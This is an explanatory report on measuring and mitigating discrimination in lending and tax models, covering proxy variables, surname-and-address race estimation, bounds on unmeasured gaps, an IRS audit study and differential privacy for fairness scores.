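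A correlation test and Sharma's test both examine one input at a time, so neither accounts for what inputs reveal in combination. Each of the 100 weak facts has a correlation of only 0.16 with group B. A screen could put every one of them on the green list, and a model with all 100 could still identify the group almost perfectly. To check for this, the compliance team can train a second model to predict the group from all the permitted inputs at once. With enough inputs it will usually succeed to some degree, so success alone is not a good reason to reject anything. The team also has to find out what the credit model does with the information.

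### Finding proxies inside a model

One way to find proxies for a protected attribute is to examine the model's calculation. In *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018) search for any part of the calculation that both correlates closely with the attribute and influences the result. Such a part can combine several inputs, so their method can find a proxy that was missed when each input was checked separately.

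A team that has repayment records and group labels can also fit the model twice, with and without the group, and compare the weights. In the example, the penalty for the district is 8 points without the group and 4 with it, and the difference is the proxy effect. In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) apply this comparison to insurance prices and flag an input if the change in its weight is statistically significant and exceeds 10 per cent. Their data are the premiums that 34 Illinois car insurers quoted to one standard driver, a 30-year-old schoolteacher, in 923 postal areas. With the usual formula for statistical significance, they flagged none of the insurers. That formula treats the two regressions as independent, although both use the same prices, and so overstates the uncertainty about the change in weight. With a corrected formula, the change was significant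 for all 34 and exceeded 10 per cent for 16.

The same insurers charged $34 to $158 more a year in mainly minority areas than in white areas of comparable risk. Huang and Hooker treat their analysis as an illustration because they know the racial make-up of each area but not the race of any driver.

In the linear example, an auditor who tests prices or scores can miss the proxy effect. The blind model's score depends only on the district, so adding the group to a regression of the score on the district doesn't change the district's weight. Half of that weight is still a proxy effect, but the auditor can detect it only by regressing actual repayment on both the district and the group.

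### Keeping an input without its proxy effect

A lender that finds a proxy variable can remove it, but the variable may also contain information the lender has good reason to use. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose a way to keep that information. The lender first trains the model with the protected attribute included, so that each permitted input gets its own weight, b, instead of b + cd. When scoring people, it then replaces the attribute with the population average. Everyone gets the same value, so the attribute cannot separate one applicant from another.

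Group B makes up a fifth of the lender's applicants, so the average of G is 0.2 and the score becomes:

0.704 − 0.04X − 0.08 × 0.2 = 0.688 − 0.04X.

The table compares this with three alternatives. The gap is the difference between the groups' average scores, and the typical error is the root-mean-square difference between the score and the true chance of repaying. The scores and averages are in per cent, and the last two columns are in percentage points.

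| Model | Score outside district | Score in district | Average, group A | Average, group B | Gap | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses district and group | A 70.4, B 62.4 | A 66.4, B 58.4 | 70.0 | 60.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Uses district only | 69.6 | 61.6 | 68.8 | 64.8 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Pope and Sydnor | 68.8 | 64.8 | 68.4 | 66.4 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Uses neither | 68.0 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 0 | 4.2 |

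Pope and Sydnor's method halves the blind model's gap and loses less accuracy than removing the district. It can also change decisions. With a cut-off of 64 per cent, the blind model would refuse everyone in the district, while theirs would approve them. Pope and Sydnor tested the method on data from an American programme that predicts which unemployed people will need most help to find work, and it kept more accuracy than excluding the contentious inputs. In the *Iowa Law Review*, Prince and Schwarcz (2020) list a similar idea among possible remedies for proxy discrimination. The law would require the use of models that isolate the predictive power of "non-suspect variables".

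The method has limits. If the inputs together identify the group almost perfectly, the regression cannot reliably separate the group's effect from theirs. If the compliance team has only estimates of people's race, errors in those estimates will generally leave some of the proxy effect in the other weights. The method also requires group labels for training, though not for scoring.

Sharma instead proposes altering the input. A second model, trained with group labels, uses the other inputs to calculate a correction to each person's proxy variable. Sharma tested this on Californian census data, using education to help predict income. People whom the census classes as "some other race" made up 29 per cent of those without a high-school diploma, against about 12 per cent overall. The mildest of three successful corrections reduced their share in the most revealing band to 24 per cent and kept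 89 per cent of the accuracy that education had added. The strongest reduced their share to 14 per cent and kept 51 per cent of that added accuracy. But the correction can work only because the other inputs together still carry information about race, even though each passed the screen individually.

### Proxy effects and real differences

Two points of the blind model's 4-point gap arise because a larger share of group B lives in the district, where people are slightly less likely to repay, whatever their group. The other two arise because the model uses the district as a proxy for group B. Pope and Sydnor's method removes only the proxy effect. A lender that wants to close the rest of the gap has to change something else, such as its cut-off or the loans it offers, or ignore information that predicts repayment.

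The law also treats these two cases differently. Deliberately using an input as a stand-in for race is disparate treatment, while a gap that arises from a real difference in risk can at most be disparate impact.

The size of a gap cannot show which explanation is right. Weber and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Bartlett and colleagues in which algorithmic lenders charged Latino and African American borrowers 5.3 basis points (0.053 percentage points) more interest on home-purchase mortgages. The researchers suspected that the algorithms were exploiting differences in neighbourhood or shopping behaviour, but the price difference does not prove this.

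Some lenders make the opposite mistake. A lawyer at one institution told Black and colleagues that it compares a model's predictions with each group's past default rate and considers the model low-risk if it does not widen the difference between groups. By itself, this check would pass the model in the table that openly uses group membership, because that model's average score for each group equals the group's repayment rate.

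Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the two explanations in *Predictably Unequal?*, using about 10 million American mortgages from 2009 to 2013. They predicted default with a logit model, the traditional formula for yes-or-no outcomes, and with machine learning, including a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The random forest rated about 65 per cent of white and Asian borrowers less risky than the logit model did, but only about 50 per cent of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

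Fuster and colleagues found that most of the difference came from the random forest's greater flexibility in relating the permitted inputs to default, rather than from inferring people's race. Suppose the risk of default rises sharply below a certain income. A simple formula smooths out that rise and underestimates the risk for the poorest borrowers. A flexible model corrects the error, which raises the predicted risk for a group with more poor borrowers. This happens even if nothing in the data reveals who belongs to the group, so removing proxies would do little to prevent it. Fuster and colleagues also found that machine learning would help some people in disadvantaged groups to get a mortgage.

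These loans are old, and a lender with more data on each borrower might get a different result. Prince and Schwarcz expect proxy discrimination to become a bigger problem as AI improves and data sets grow. Their view is supported by the fact that many weak clues combined can predict a protected attribute better than any one of them alone.

### Is a blind model better than one that sees race?

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that hiding race from a model can harm the people this is meant to protect. They say a decision-maker who cares about fairness should still want the most accurate prediction, with race included, and should pursue fairness when deciding how to use it, for example by setting a different cut-off for each group. When they tested this on college admissions, the race-aware procedure admitted a more diverse class than the blind one and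 fewer students who later got low grades, according to Inside Higher Ed. The same test score corresponded to different college grades for Black and white students, and only a model with access to race could adjust for that.

That was before the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023, and the result depends on separate cut-offs by race. American lenders may not set these, so the case for blindness is much stronger in credit. Suppose the invented lender approves everyone with a score of at least 65 per cent. The model that uses district and group approves all 800 members of group A and nobody from group B. The blind model also approves 800 people, 720 from group A and 80 from group B. About 557 of the blind model's borrowers would repay, against 560 for the other model, so using group membership would gain the lender about three good loans while denying credit to all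 of group B.

A rule against using race is also easy to check, because an examiner only has to read the list of inputs. It keeps a model from directly penalizing applicants for their group's average record, although a proxy variable can reintroduce some of that penalty.

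## How does the compliance team measure gaps between groups nobody recorded?

Outside mortgage lending, the compliance team knows the decision on each applicant but rarely knows the applicant's group, so it must find the group in another source or estimate it.

### Where group data come from

People can report which group they belong to, but few do. LinkedIn's voluntary survey on race covers about 6 per cent of its American members, according to Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*. When LinkedIn's staff tried to correct statistically for differences between members who answered and those who didn't, they got the direction of the gaps right but not their size. Job applicants may also stay silent for fear of discrimination. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, cite research in which people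 withheld their gender for this reason when applying for jobs in fields dominated by the other sex.

The compulsory records on mortgage applicants are far more complete. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) draws on about 17 million applications from 2011 and 2012, most of them useful mainly for checking estimates of race against what applicants reported. They don't give a card company the race of its own customers, and mortgage applicants are probably not typical of card applicants.

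Some outside records can supply the missing attribute for part of a population. North Carolina required voters to state their race until 1993 and has made the question optional since. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) matched voters to taxpayers by name and address and found a unique match for 47 per cent, or about 2.5 million records. Such matching misses people who don't register to vote or who have moved, and few states record voters' race.

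The compliance team can still use names and addresses, which every lender has. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) describes how the bureau estimated race when it examined lenders. The census list it used contains 151,671 surnames, each shared by at least 100 people, and covers about 90 per cent of the population. The bureau left out applicants whose surnames were not on the list or whose addresses it could not match to a five-digit postcode or smaller area. It estimated sex from first names, using Social Security records.

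### From a surname and an address to a probability

BISG, the usual method for race, starts with the surname. On the census list, 73 per cent of people called Smith are white and about 22 per cent are Black. The method then updates these figures with the address, using Bayes' rule:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / [sum over all groups r′ of P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)].

Here r is a racial or ethnic group, s is a surname, and g is a small area. P(r | s) is the group's share of people with the surname, and P(g | r) is the share of the group's adults nationwide who live in the area. To compare groups, the team need only divide each group's share of the area's adults by its share of all American adults, because the area's total population cancels out.

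Take a Smith in a census tract in Autauga County, Alabama, where 86 per cent of adults are white and 10 per cent Black. The CFPB uses six groups, but three are enough to show the arithmetic:

| Group | Share of Smiths | Share of the tract | Share of US adults | First × second ÷ third | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.937 | 0.83 |
| Black | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.183 | 0.16 |
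| All others | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.010 | 0.01 |

Each figure in the last column is a product divided by the sum of the products, 1.130. For someone named Smith in an area that was 75 per cent Black and 20 per cent white, the same calculation would give an 86 per cent probability of being Black.

The multiplication is valid only if surname and place are independent within each group. For example, a Black person called Smith must be as likely to live in a given tract as a Black person called Washington. This assumption is doubtful for broad categories like Asian, because Vietnamese and Indian families have different surnames and often live in different places. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) reports that Greengard and Gelman measured the resulting bias and proposed using state voter files, which show how often each surname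 occurs in each place.

Other variants add information. Bayesian Improved First Name and Surname Geocoding (BIFSG) includes the first name, which helps distinguish Black and white people who share a surname. The *ZRP Model Development Documentation* describes a machine-learning model that uses first, middle and last names and many more facts about the area. Its developers report a significant gain in accuracy over BISG, but they trained it on voters in Florida, Georgia and North Carolina, so it may not perform as well elsewhere.

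BISG is less accurate for Black and white people than for Asian and Hispanic people, according to Tessin's conference slides on the method. As the Smith example suggests, this may be because many Black and white Americans share surnames, so BISG has to rely mainly on addresses to distinguish them. The probabilities also describe all of an area's residents, who may not resemble those who apply for a loan.

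### Assign a group or use the probability?

A compliance team can estimate a gap from these probabilities in two ways. It can assign each applicant to a group whenever the probability passes a threshold, such as 50 or 80 per cent, and then compare approval rates as if those assignments were correct. Or it can count each applicant partly in every group, so the Smith in Alabama would count as 0.83 of a white applicant and 0.16 of a Black one.

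Assigning people to groups produces many wrong labels. Elzayn and colleagues tested this approach using BIFSG on the North Carolina voters. With a 50 per cent probability threshold, they identified 68 per cent of the Black taxpayers, but 35 per cent of the people they labelled Black were not Black. With a 90 per cent threshold, they made fewer false identifications but identified only 29 per cent of the Black taxpayers.

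Wrong labels would matter less if they fell at random, but they tend to follow the outcome. The invented lender shows how. Its true statistical parity gap is 15 points, with 60 per cent of group A and 45 per cent of group B approved. Suppose its compliance team knows only where people live: group B makes up 60 per cent of the 200 applicants in the district and 10 per cent of the 800 elsewhere. With a 50 per cent threshold, everyone in the district counts as group B and everyone else as group A. The same 15-point gap can then arise in three ways:

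| | Approved in district (A, B) | Approved elsewhere (A, B) | True gap | Gap by likeliest group | Gap by weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours fare alike | 33%, 33% | 63%, 63% | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| Group B fares worse than its neighbours | 60%, 45% | 60%, 45% | 15 | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| Group B fares better than its neighbours | 15%, 25% | 65%, 75% | 15 | 45 | 22.5 |

In the top row, assignment doubles the gap because it compares two places instead of two groups. It counts members of group B who live elsewhere, and who mostly get loans, as group A. Chen and colleagues construct a more extreme case, in which a lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. The true gap is 40 points, but assignment measures it as 100.

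Weighting gets the top row right and the other two wrong. Its error has a simple formula, which Chen and colleagues derive. Let Y be 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, let Z be the information behind the estimate (here, the place), and let 1ᵤ be 1 for members of group u and 0 for everyone else. The weighted approval rate for group u is the sum of each applicant's probability times Y, divided by the sum of the probabilities. With many applicants, it approaches:

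E[P(u | Z) × E(Y | Z)] / P(u).

The true rate is:

E[E(1ᵤ × Y | Z)] / P(u).

Within a cell, meaning all the applicants with the same Z, the average of a product minus the product of the averages is the covariance. So:

weighted rate − true rate = −E[Cov(1ᵤ, Y | Z)] / P(u).

The error is the negative of the average within-cell covariance between group membership and outcome, divided by the group's share of all applicants. With two groups, if s is group u's share of a cell, the covariance in that cell is s(1 − s) times the difference between the groups' approval rates there.

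For the middle row of the table, group B's covariance is 0.6 × 0.4 × (−0.15) = −0.036 in the district and 0.1 × 0.9 × (−0.15) = −0.0135 elsewhere. A fifth of applicants live in the district, so the weighted average is −0.018. Dividing by group B's share, 0.2, and changing the sign gives an error of +9 points, so group B's estimated rate is 54 per cent instead of 45. Group A's estimated rate is too low by 0.018/0.8, or 2.25 points, which makes it 57.75 per cent. The estimated gap is therefore 3.75 points, a quarter of the real one, and the estimated adverse impact ratio is 0.94 instead of 0.75.

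Weighting therefore understates a gap when the worse-treated group also does worse than others in the same cell, and overstates it when that group does better than them. It is exactly right if outcome and group are unrelated within each cell. That would be true if the group estimate used every input to the credit model, because the model would then make the same decision for everyone in a cell. But BISG uses surname and address, while the credit model uses income and debts, which can differ between groups on the same street.

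On real mortgage applications, Chen and colleagues found that assignment generally exaggerated the gaps between white and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting understated them. They estimated race from location alone because the public data contain no surnames. Weighting understated the gaps because most people lived in tracts where white applicants had higher approval rates than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. Assignment exaggerated them because it could identify Black and Hispanic applicants only in heavily Black or Hispanic tracts, where approval rates were lower than for members of the same groups elsewhere. For Asian applicants, assignment could overstate or understate the gap, and weighting understated it only slightly.

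Raising the threshold from 50 to 90 per cent increased the share of applicants with no label from 6.5 to 63 per cent and exaggerated the gap more. The lower threshold gave a smaller error on these data only because two errors partly cancelled, and there is no reason to expect that with another lender. Weighting seems the better default because it has one source of error, and a team that knows how neighbours from different groups compare can at least tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

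### What the data can prove without assumptions

The compliance team has to work with group and outcome in separate datasets. The lender's file links approvals to addresses, and the census links addresses to race, but neither links approvals to race. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) prove in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* that such data generally cannot determine the gap between groups, however many records there are. They conclude that any single estimate is "fundamentally spurious" unless the team adds an assumption, and they calculate the full range of gaps that fit the data.

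For two groups, suppose a cell has n applicants, m of whom belong to group B, and the lender approved k applicants in total. The number of approved members of group B is at most the smaller of m and k. It is at least m + k − n, or zero if that is negative, because the lender refused only n − k people.

In the middle row of the table, for example, the lender approved 102 of 200 applicants in the district and 468 of 800 elsewhere. The district contains 120 members of group B, and between 22 and 102 of them got loans. The other 80 members are elsewhere, and anywhere from none to all of them got loans. Group B's overall approval rate could therefore be anything from 11 to 91 per cent. Since the lender approved 570 people in all, group A's rate would be 68.5 per cent if group B's were 11 per cent, and 48.5 per cent if group B's were 91 per cent. The gap is therefore between 57.5 points in group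 A's favour and 42.5 points in group B's.

A range that wide is of little use, but better information about group membership narrows it quickly. Suppose the team used names and addresses to sort applicants into two cells, one of 200 people with 190 members of group B and one of 800 with 10. If the lender approved 90 people in the first cell and 480 in the second, the gap in approval rates must lie between 8.75 and 21.25 percentage points, and the team could report a gap without assuming anything about neighbours. In real data, Kallus and colleagues found wide ranges for mortgage decisions when they used location and income, but narrow ones in a study of drug doses, where genetic data predicted race very well. Mild extra assumptions about how outcomes vary with income helped only slightly.

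In *Beyond Internal Data*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) propose that a bank combine its own records with census tables, list many joint distributions that fit both, and use the average gap across them as an estimate. In 25,000 simulated cases, the range of gaps across these distributions always contained the true gap, and the average was 0.2 points too low overall. But the errors in individual cases had a spread of about 15 points, as large as the invented lender's gap. The researchers also drew their simulated populations at random, which gave no reason to expect bias in either direction. Real neighbourhoods do produce bias, as the mortgage data showed. The tests also covered only three yes-or-no variables at a time.

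Another approach, which *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) calls quantification, estimates what share of a set of people belongs to each group, without needing to label any individual correctly. If a team could establish that group B made up 15.8 per cent of approved applicants and 25.6 per cent of refused ones, it could calculate that 90 of the group's applicants were approved and 110 refused, which gives the 45 per cent approval rate.

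### The study of American tax audits

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, audits about one return in 200. It neither records taxpayers' race nor uses it to choose whom to audit. Elzayn and colleagues investigated whether it still audited Black taxpayers more often. Most of the researchers worked at universities, and some worked at the IRS or the Treasury. They also limited access to identifying data. Treasury economists carried out the steps that required names and passed anonymised results to the rest of the team.

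The data covered about 148 million returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits. The researchers used BIFSG to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black. Data on race by first name came from mortgage applications, and data on race by surname came from the census. Location meant the taxpayer's census block group, which typically has 600 to 3,000 residents. First name, surname and location were all available for 73 per cent of returns, and the researchers used whatever they had for the rest. The average probability was 12.2 per cent, matching the Black share of the population.

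Calculating the range of Kallus and colleagues would not have helped, because it could not show even which group the IRS audited more. The researchers instead combined two estimates with opposite errors. The first was the weighted estimate. For the second, they fitted a straight line relating audits to the probability of being Black, and used its slope as the difference between a probability of zero and one of 100 per cent. If Y is 1 for an audited return, B is 1 for a Black taxpayer and b is the estimated probability, then:

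Weighted estimate = true gap − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B).

Slope estimate = true gap + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b).

The covariance in the weighted estimate is positive if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others with the same estimated probability of being Black. The covariance in the slope estimate is positive if, among people of the same race, the IRS audits those with a higher estimated probability more often. If both are positive, the weighted estimate is too low and the slope estimate is too high, so the true gap lies between them. If both are negative, the errors are reversed and the true gap still lies between the two estimates.

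The invented lender shows when this method works. In the middle row of the earlier table, approval rates are 51 per cent in the district and 58.5 per cent elsewhere, a difference of 7.5 points for a 50-point difference in probability, so the slope is 15. The two estimates are 3.75 and 15, and the true gap is at the upper end. In the top row they are 15 and 60, and the true gap is at the lower end. In the bottom row they are 22.5 and 90, and both are too high, because group B is approved more often than its neighbours while both groups are approved less often in the district. Using the method therefore requires evidence that the two covariances have the same sign.

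For the tax returns, the weighted estimate gave audit rates of 1.24 per cent for Black taxpayers and 0.43 per cent for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The slope estimate gave 1.71 and 0.36 per cent, a gap of 1.34 points. If the true figures lay between the two estimates, the IRS was auditing Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others.

The researchers checked this against the North Carolina voters, whose race they knew. Both covariances were positive there, and very unlikely to be so by chance. The actual gap among these voters was 0.84 points, or 1.28 after the researchers weighted them to resemble the whole country, and both figures fall inside the national range. This is strong support, though the voters the researchers could match may differ from other taxpayers in ways that weighting does not correct. Voter records from six other states gave similar results for the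 covariances. Estimating race from location alone widened the range to between 0.70 and 1.74 points.

The check also showed that the upper limit can fail. Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for workers on low and middle incomes. Among claimants, the gap was between 1.95 and 2.89 points, and the weighted North Carolina figure, 2.39, fell inside that range. Among other taxpayers, the range was only 0.10 to 0.18 points, and the North Carolina figure, 0.27, was above it. The researchers had already found that they could not tell whether one of the two covariances was positive or negative for this second group.

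The estimates were good enough to investigate the cause of the gap. Black claimants were audited more often than others who had underreported similar amounts of tax, so differences in underreporting could not explain the whole gap. The researchers then used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers to simulate other ways of selecting claimants for audit. Choosing those most likely to have overclaimed credits, which is the stated aim of the main IRS programme, led to more audits of Black claimants. Black claimants were audited less than others when the simulation chose those who had underreported the most tax from any source. The largest underreported sums came from people who hid business income, who were disproportionately not Black.

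Changing the target would uncover more unpaid tax but make audits more expensive. With the same number of audits, the simulated model that targeted all underreported tax found about $4.1 billion a year, against $2.3 billion for the model that targeted overclaimed credits. Its audits cost about $134 million instead of $13 million, because business returns take longer to check. Neither model uses race, but the agency's choice of what to predict largely determined which group it audited more. Nobody could have measured that effect without estimating race.

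Tax researchers have since used similar methods elsewhere. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) examines the mortgage interest deduction, which may mainly benefit groups with high rates of home ownership.

### What the audit should report

The invented lender's 3.75-point gap is calculated correctly, but reporting it alone would be bad advice to executives. They would need to know that the figure comes from weighting, that it is too low if group B does worse than its neighbours, and that the slope estimate is 15. They would also need to know how many applicants the team left out for lack of a usable name or address, and the result of any check against recorded race. Without such a check, the team should also report the wide range from −42.5 to 57.5 points, because the data alone cannot narrow it.

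*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) proposes a standard of nine disclosures. Its central idea is that an audit should publish each rate alongside a baseline showing how much the rate would vary anyway. Tomar tested this on census data with known race and sex, hiding some of the labels from the methods under comparison and checking whether the audit recommended a different method. Hiding labels changed the recommendation in 37.3 per cent of comparisons, while rerunning the audit with complete labels and a different random seed changed it in 53.8 per cent.

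This does not show that missing labels are harmless. The reruns also used different samples of people, which raised the baseline. More importantly, Tomar hid labels only while fitting and applying the methods, and used all of them to measure the gaps. A compliance team that infers attributes also lacks recorded labels when it measures gaps, which adds uncertainty that the experiment did not test.

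Results for small subgroups need particular care. When Tomar reran the same model with complete labels, the combination of race and sex with the lowest accuracy changed 58 per cent of the time. An audit that reports the worst-off subgroup should therefore also report how often that subgroup changes when the model is rerun.

### Groups that names do not reveal

BISG works because surnames and neighbourhoods differ by race and the census publishes the figures. Few other protected attributes meet both conditions. The Fair Housing Act covers disability, as Chen and colleagues note, so a mortgage lender can break the law by discriminating against disabled applicants. But the lender can infer almost nothing about disability from a surname, and little from an address.

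Suppose that, according to census tables, 10 per cent of people in one area and 20 per cent in another are disabled, and the lender approved 57 per cent of applicants in each. By the earlier calculation, the approval rate for disabled applicants could be anything from zero to 100 per cent. Weighting would still produce a precise-looking estimate of a zero gap, because the two areas have equal approval rates, however the lender treated disabled applicants within each area.

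Religion and sexual orientation are just as hard to estimate in most places. First names predict sex fairly well but don't indicate gender identity. Race estimates can also miss a group. The census tables behind BISG count people of Middle Eastern origin as white, so the results would not show whether a lender was turning them away. For such attributes, the team has to ask people directly, under the self-test exception or a similar rule, or send testers who differ only in the attribute. The team's report should list the attributes it could not test, because readers may otherwise assume that it tested for disability, for example, and found no gap.

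### The objection to guessing

Some people object to inferring race even when the method is accurate. An applicant who chose not to state their race gets an estimate anyway, usually without knowing it. The estimate relies on the same cues a prejudiced clerk would use, the applicant's name and address. It also treats race as a fixed fact that can be looked up in a table. Wang and colleagues note that *Gender Shades*, a study of face-analysis software, recorded skin type instead of race because racial labels change over time and between places. Skin type suits a test of cameras and software, but a lender has less freedom to avoid racial labels because the law it must obey is about race.

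Osoba and colleagues list more practical dangers. Someone could identify individuals from supposedly anonymous totals or reuse the data to discriminate, and people may stop trusting an organisation that holds such estimates. These harms fall hardest on the groups the measurement is meant to protect. To limit these risks, LinkedIn never assigns anyone a single race. It calculates probabilities when a test needs them, encrypts them at once and deletes them afterwards. The company argues that without measurement, biases in its systems would go undetected. The tax study supports that argument, because an agency that held no data on race had not measured a threefold difference in its audit rates.

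Weighting avoids labelling individuals, but it does not treat them equally. A Black woman called Smith in the Alabama tract counts mostly as white, so if a lender turns her down unfairly, most of her refusal is counted in the white average. Black people in mainly white areas therefore contribute least to the evidence about how lenders treat Black people, and a method that looks neutral can miss unfair treatment of them.

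The case against guessing is strongest when an organisation acts on the guess about one person. An estimate that is right on average can support a finding about a lender's prices but still be a poor guide to which borrowers should be compensated. The CFPB used BISG in its case against the car lender Ally, which ended in a $98 million settlement in 2013, and then had to decide which borrowers to contact about compensation. Edgeworth Economics' *The Problems In CFPB Process For Identifying Race* (2016) predicted that the bureau would write to many people who were not Black, Hispanic or Asian.

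## Do fairness scores reveal who belongs to which group?

Once a compliance team can measure a model's fairness gap, it has to decide how much to tell the developers. Answering fairness queries with a single score per model is a compromise between giving them full access and telling them nothing. Hamman and colleagues proved that exact scores can identify individuals, even though each score is an average over many people, such as a 15-point gap measured across 1,000.

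### From scores to people

Suppose the developers at the invented lender submit two models that agree on everyone in the audit set except one applicant, whom only the second model approves. If the applicant is in group A, that group's approval rate rises from 480/800 to 481/800 and the gap grows by 0.125 percentage points. If the applicant is in group B, that group's rate rises from 90/200 to 91/200 and the gap shrinks by 0.5 percentage points. The developers know whose decision changed, so they can work out the applicant's group by comparing the two scores. The queries would look normal because the models are almost equally accurate and developers routinely make small changes.

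Each score is a weighted sum of a model's outputs, with weight 1/N_A for each member of group A and −1/N_B for each member of group B, where N_A and N_B are the group sizes. The developers know the outputs but not the weights. Hamman and colleagues prove that exact scores for n models reveal the group of everyone in an audit set of n people if the models' outputs are linearly independent, meaning that no model's list of outputs is a weighted sum of the others'. When group B is much smaller than group A, a number of scores proportional to N_B × log(n/N_B) is enough if the models are suitably varied.

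A test of whether fairness scores reveal race used the Adult dataset, a standard set of records for predicting who earns more than $50,000. The test included only Black and white people, about 10 per cent of whom were Black. In an audit set of 100 people, 40 exact scores were enough to reveal everyone's race. For 1,000 people, 400 scores were enough.

Reporting the size of the gap without saying which group does better offers little protection. Developers can still sort people into two groups, and the smaller one is usually easy to identify. The equal opportunity gap exposes only people who would repay, because it leaves everyone else out.

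A card company's compliance team infers protected attributes, so the fairness scores would leak its estimates. If the team weights applicants by probability, approving someone with a 60 per cent chance of belonging to group B lowers the gap by 0.6/200 − 0.4/800, or 0.25 percentage points, and a developer can work out the 60 per cent from that change. Leaking an estimate may be less harmful than leaking a recorded race, since the estimate could be wrong, but lenders keep the estimates from developers too.

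A file of exact scores weakens the lender's claim that its developers could not have known anyone's race, even if no developer tries to infer it. Hamman and colleagues leave open whether answering such queries breaks the law. They distinguish it from guessing someone's sex from their working hours, because the compliance team calculates its answers from the protected attributes themselves. Encrypting the calculation does not stop the leak, because the developers still receive the result.

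### What differential privacy promises

The compliance team can add a random amount to each score before releasing it. Differential privacy is a way to decide how much. Take two audit sets, S and S′, that are identical except for one person's group. A method M of answering queries is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible answers T:

P[M(S) in T] ≤ e^ε × P[M(S′) in T].

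Changing one person's group can make any answer at most e^ε times as likely. A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise. A looser version adds a small constant, δ, to this limit, which allows a small probability that the guarantee fails.

The limit also applies to what a developer can learn. A fifth of the lender's applicants are in group B, so the odds that a given applicant belongs to it are 0.25 before any query. With ε = 1, an answer can multiply those odds by at most 2.7, which would raise the probability from 20 to about 40 per cent. This limit holds even if the developer already knows everyone else's group. With ε = 5, an answer can multiply the odds by up to 148, which would raise the probability to 97 per cent.

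How much noise this takes depends on the sensitivity of the score, which is the most it can change when one person's group changes. For the lender's current model, the largest change comes from moving an approved applicant from group B to group A:

481/801 − 89/199 = 0.6005 − 0.4472 = 0.1533.

The gap was 0.15, so it has moved by about 0.33 points. The team has to protect answers about any model the developers might submit, and other models can be more sensitive. For groups of these sizes, the maximum change is:

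1/(N_A + 1) + 1/N_B = 1/801 + 1/200 = 0.0062, or about 0.62 points.

The simplest method, the Laplace mechanism, instead uses the largest possible change over all audit sets of 1,000 people, whatever the group sizes. The worst case is a group B with only two members, one approved and one refused. Moving the refused member to group A raises group B's approval rate from 50 to 100 per cent. If the model approves everyone in group A, that group's rate also falls slightly, and the total change is:

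1/2 + 1/(n − 1) = 1/2 + 1/999 = 0.501, or about 50 points.

The lender's actual group B has 200 members, so this method adds about 80 times as much noise as a sensitivity of 0.62 points would require.

### Fitting the noise to the data

The team cannot use the 0.62 points directly, because that figure depends on the size of each group, which is part of what the team has to protect. If the amount of noise changed sharply when one person's group changed, someone could use that amount to learn about the person's group.

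Smooth sensitivity solves this problem. For each number k, the team finds the largest sensitivity among the audit sets it could reach by changing the groups of k people, then multiplies it by e^(−βk), so that more distant sets count for less. The smooth sensitivity is the largest of these results. It changes only slightly when one person's group changes, so the amount of noise reveals little about that person's group.

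Hamman and colleagues derive it for m queries about the statistical parity gap, where group B is the smaller group and β = ε/(6m). It is the larger of:

m/(N_A + 1) + m/N_B

and

e^(−ε(N_B − 2)/(6m)) × (m/(n − 1) + m/2).

The second expression is the worst case multiplied by its discount. To reach the worst case, the team would have to move 198 of group B's 200 members to group A. For one query with ε = 1, the discount is e^(−33), which is practically zero, so the smooth sensitivity is 0.62 points.

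Their method multiplies the smooth sensitivity by 6/ε and by a random number from the Cauchy distribution. For the lender, half of all answers would be within 3.7 points of the true gap. With noise fitted to the worst case, half would be within 35 points, which is too imprecise to measure a gap of 15. But the Cauchy distribution often produces extreme values, so one answer in ten would be wrong by more than 23 points. If the team accepts a small δ, it can use Laplace noise with smooth sensitivity instead, which makes extreme errors rarer.

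### The experiments

Hamman and colleagues compared the two kinds of noise on the Adult data. They measured leakage as the share of people whose race the queries revealed, averaged over the two races, so guessing scores about 50 per cent. Errors are in percentage points.

| People, queries | ε | Average error, smooth | Average error, worst case | Leakage, smooth | Leakage, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
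| 100, 40 | 5 | 7.8 | 66.0 | 55% | 57% |
| 100, 40 | 10 | 1.2 | 23.7 | 49% | 43% |
| 100, 40 | 100 | 0.07 | 2.8 | 67% | 47% |
| 100, 40 | No noise | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000, 400 | 5 | 14.0 | 89.3 | 52% | 49% |
| 1,000, 400 | 10 | 4.2 | 21.6 | 52% | 52% |
| 1,000, 400 | 100 | 0.02 | 5.4 | 55% | 49% |
| 1,000, 400 | No noise | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

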